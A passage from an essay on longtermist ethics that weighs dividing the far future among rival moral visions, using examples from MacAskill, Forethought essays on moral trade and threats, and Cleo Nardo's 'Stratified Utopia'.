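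MacAskill accepts this. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. His argument supports searching hard for the best future rather than building the best one anyone has thought of so far.

A reader in the discussion thread asked why people should aim at such a narrow target if they will probably miss it and could end up somewhere good by making steady improvements instead. Moorhouse replied that people don't have to do whatever gives them the highest chance of a great future. That might mean giving one person all the power and hoping for wise decisions, which would do great harm if the decisions were unwise. He treats the aim as a rule of thumb, and hopes that following it will usually lead to the same actions as steady improvement. The reader then brought up Gaus's "Choice", in which the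 nearby gain and the distant ideal lie in opposite directions. Moorhouse's hope doesn't help with such cases.

Someone who expects others to have the wrong values might decide to seek power. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a person with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold. If only a few other people share her values, she might raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what she could achieve with all the power. The essay argues that she could probably do more good by assuming that people will tend to agree under good conditions, and working to create those conditions.

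### A certain quarter, or a one-in-four chance of everything

People could divide the future among several visions instead of choosing one. Suppose four groups with different visions are equally powerful. They can each take a quarter of all resources, or draw lots and let the winner take everything. In the table, a group scores 100 if it controls everything. Assume for now that no group cares what the others do.

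| How a group values resources | Certain quarter | One-in-four chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 25 | 25 |
| By the square root of the amount | 50 | 25 |
| It needs only 1% of them | 100 | 25 |
| By the square of the amount | 6.25 | 25 |
| It needs all of them | 0 | 25 |

For a hedonist who thinks twice as many happy people are twice as good, dividing humanity among different visions makes the result more predictable but no better or worse on average. A religious community that wants one valley to live in does much better with a guaranteed share. People who want all of humanity to pursue a single goal do worse, because having only a quarter of humanity pursue it doesn't satisfy them.

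Even if the other groups do harm, the hedonist has no reason to prefer the lottery, as long as harm is also proportional to resources. Sharing would mean three quarters of the harm for certain, while the lottery would mean a three in four chance of all of it. So although she has the strongest reason to want the best possible future, she loses nothing on average by sharing it. Sharing can even benefit her if the groups want different things.

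### Trading for moral reasons

In a moral trade, people exchange things because each thinks the result makes the world better. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops dropping litter, and both are pleased.

Trades about the distant future could be much larger. If most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a few want to maximise total wellbeing, the first group can have this galaxy and the second can have all the others, giving both nearly everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources by producing something they both value. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they can create people who are both blissful and wise.

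Trade is harder between groups that each want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes. People who want to fill the universe with temples to one god have little to offer people who want to fill it with temples to another. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a deal that could still help such groups. Suppose everyone cares mainly about making copies of themselves, and values some shared good only a thousandth as much. If everyone agrees to spend their resources on the shared good instead, and each person gets a million times as much of it as a result, everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

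Giving more people power can also raise the chance that somebody with power wants the right thing. In an example from Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, one person in 10,000 wants to put distant galaxies to the best use, one in 10,000 wants to use them for something incompatible, and the rest are content with what is nearby. A single ruler chosen at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting the best use. Among a million people with power, about a hundred would want the best use and about a hundred would want the incompatible one, and those who want the best use would get about half of the distant galaxies. Adding more people wouldn't increase that share.

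Spreading power among more people, however, would raise the chance that someone wanted to destroy everything and was able to. When the model includes such people, the best number of people with power falls to about 10,000. The piece presents these numbers as rough guesses, with the true best number probably higher. They at least give an optimiser a reason to oppose dictators, including ones who share her values now but might change them.

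### Threats, bans and indifference

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that this sort of trade is more likely than general agreement to lead to a great future, because most people are unlikely to both discover the right moral view and act on it. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost anything, and they may disagree more once they have enough of both. They may also not care about doing what is right. Billionaires' giving is evidence against the hope that wealth will make people generous. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion.

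But trade can go wrong when people make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his standards than if he had never been able to bargain with her. If he gives in, she gets resources that he would have used for something good.

Even a few such threats could do great damage if bad things matter more than good ones. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats and 99 per cent on good things, and a bad thing counted fifty times as much as a good thing of the same size, the threats would cancel out just over half of the good. Forethought isn't sure that any legal system could both reliably prevent threats and be acceptable to everyone.

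Majorities can also block trades. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that the best goods might be illegal. A majority might ban an unfamiliar kind of experience because it seemed unnatural, even if a minority would have given up a great deal for it. If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody with the right values to trade with.

MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only if some people, but not all, have the right values and real power. Trade does need these conditions, but in the model of moral diversity, one person in 10,000 with the right values is enough, as long as most of the others don't want the same galaxies.

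### Near and far

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) applies the idea of trade to the conflict between conservative and radical utopias. Nardo distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern the near future and places near Earth, and modest resources can satisfy them. Exotic values apply just as much to the far future and distant galaxies.

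The proposal is to divide the cosmos into layers around Earth. The innermost is much like today's world, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out are layers where people live for centuries, then layers where they have whatever bodies they like, then layers where they live in simulations. The outermost layers may contain vast numbers of minds in constant bliss, or matter arranged in some valuable way that we couldn't understand. Of the three readers on Karnofsky's line, Ruth could keep a familiar Earth while Ilse's world of constant pleasure occupied other galaxies.

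Suppose each side values the resources it prefers at 100 points and the rest at 1. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5 points. If the side with mundane values gets everything nearby and the side with exotic values gets everything distant, each gets 100.

Nardo thinks such a future is desirable partly because nobody would have to mourn something they loved, but gives it only about a 5 per cent chance. That future would require resources to go to whoever values them most (75 per cent), both kinds of value to have similar influence (50 per cent), the holders of each kind to keep wanting different things (45 per cent), and the division to last (30 per cent).

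Some conflicts are also over a single place. A reader pointed out that one person may regard wild nature as a hell of suffering while another thinks a world managed entirely by AI would be torture, and both can care about what happens on Earth. Nardo expects people in the first group to care more about distant galaxies, but admits that rival claims to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem are a real problem.

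The plan also treats people in the inner layers rather badly. To protect their way of life, barriers would stop them from learning about the outer layers, where people live much better by most standards. Nardo recognises the injustice and suggests moving people outward when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection. Another option is to copy a person at several points in her life, so that one copy stays and another moves outward. But whoever stays still lives out her life in the inner layer without knowing that anywhere better exists.

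### Keeping bad societies forever

Permanently dividing people among separate societies could preserve some that ought to disappear. If twenty societies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of turning out cruel, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. A single society would have only a 10 per cent chance, but if it turned out cruel, everyone would live under it. The expected share of people living in a cruel society is 10 per cent either way.

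Other things being equal, someone who cares about the total amount of cruelty should therefore be indifferent between one design for society and several. But someone who thinks any cruel society ruins the future should prefer to risk everything on a single design. That preference is strange because it means accepting a chance of cruelty everywhere to avoid a much higher chance of a little cruelty. Still, counting good and bad things separately can lead to it.

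A strong central government could try to abolish cruel societies wherever they appeared, but it might also make the future less valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a related example, in which a world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from biological weapons but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times by making it more authoritarian and less diverse. If a surviving civilisation without this government is worth 100 points, the future would be worth 99 points on average without the government and 95 with it. The government would be worth having if it also ended cruelty that lowered the future's value by more than 4 points. But it might become cruel itself, and people would then have no other society to move to.

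Plurality would also preserve mediocre societies. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible would consider a planet of contented villagers a waste. The villagers would disagree, and they don't need rescuing as people in a cruel society do. If the hedonist is right about value, the loss is real, but it is the absence of a greater good rather than a harm to the villagers. A rule that every society must be near the best would abolish their society, even though a rule against cruelty would allow it.

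*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international treaties should lapse unless people renew them. A treaty that divided up the galaxies could work this way, letting later generations correct a bad division. However, if defending a galaxy turned out to be much easier than attacking it, taking one back from its rulers would be hard. In that case, basic protections for its inhabitants, including the right to leave, would have to be in force before the first settlers set out.
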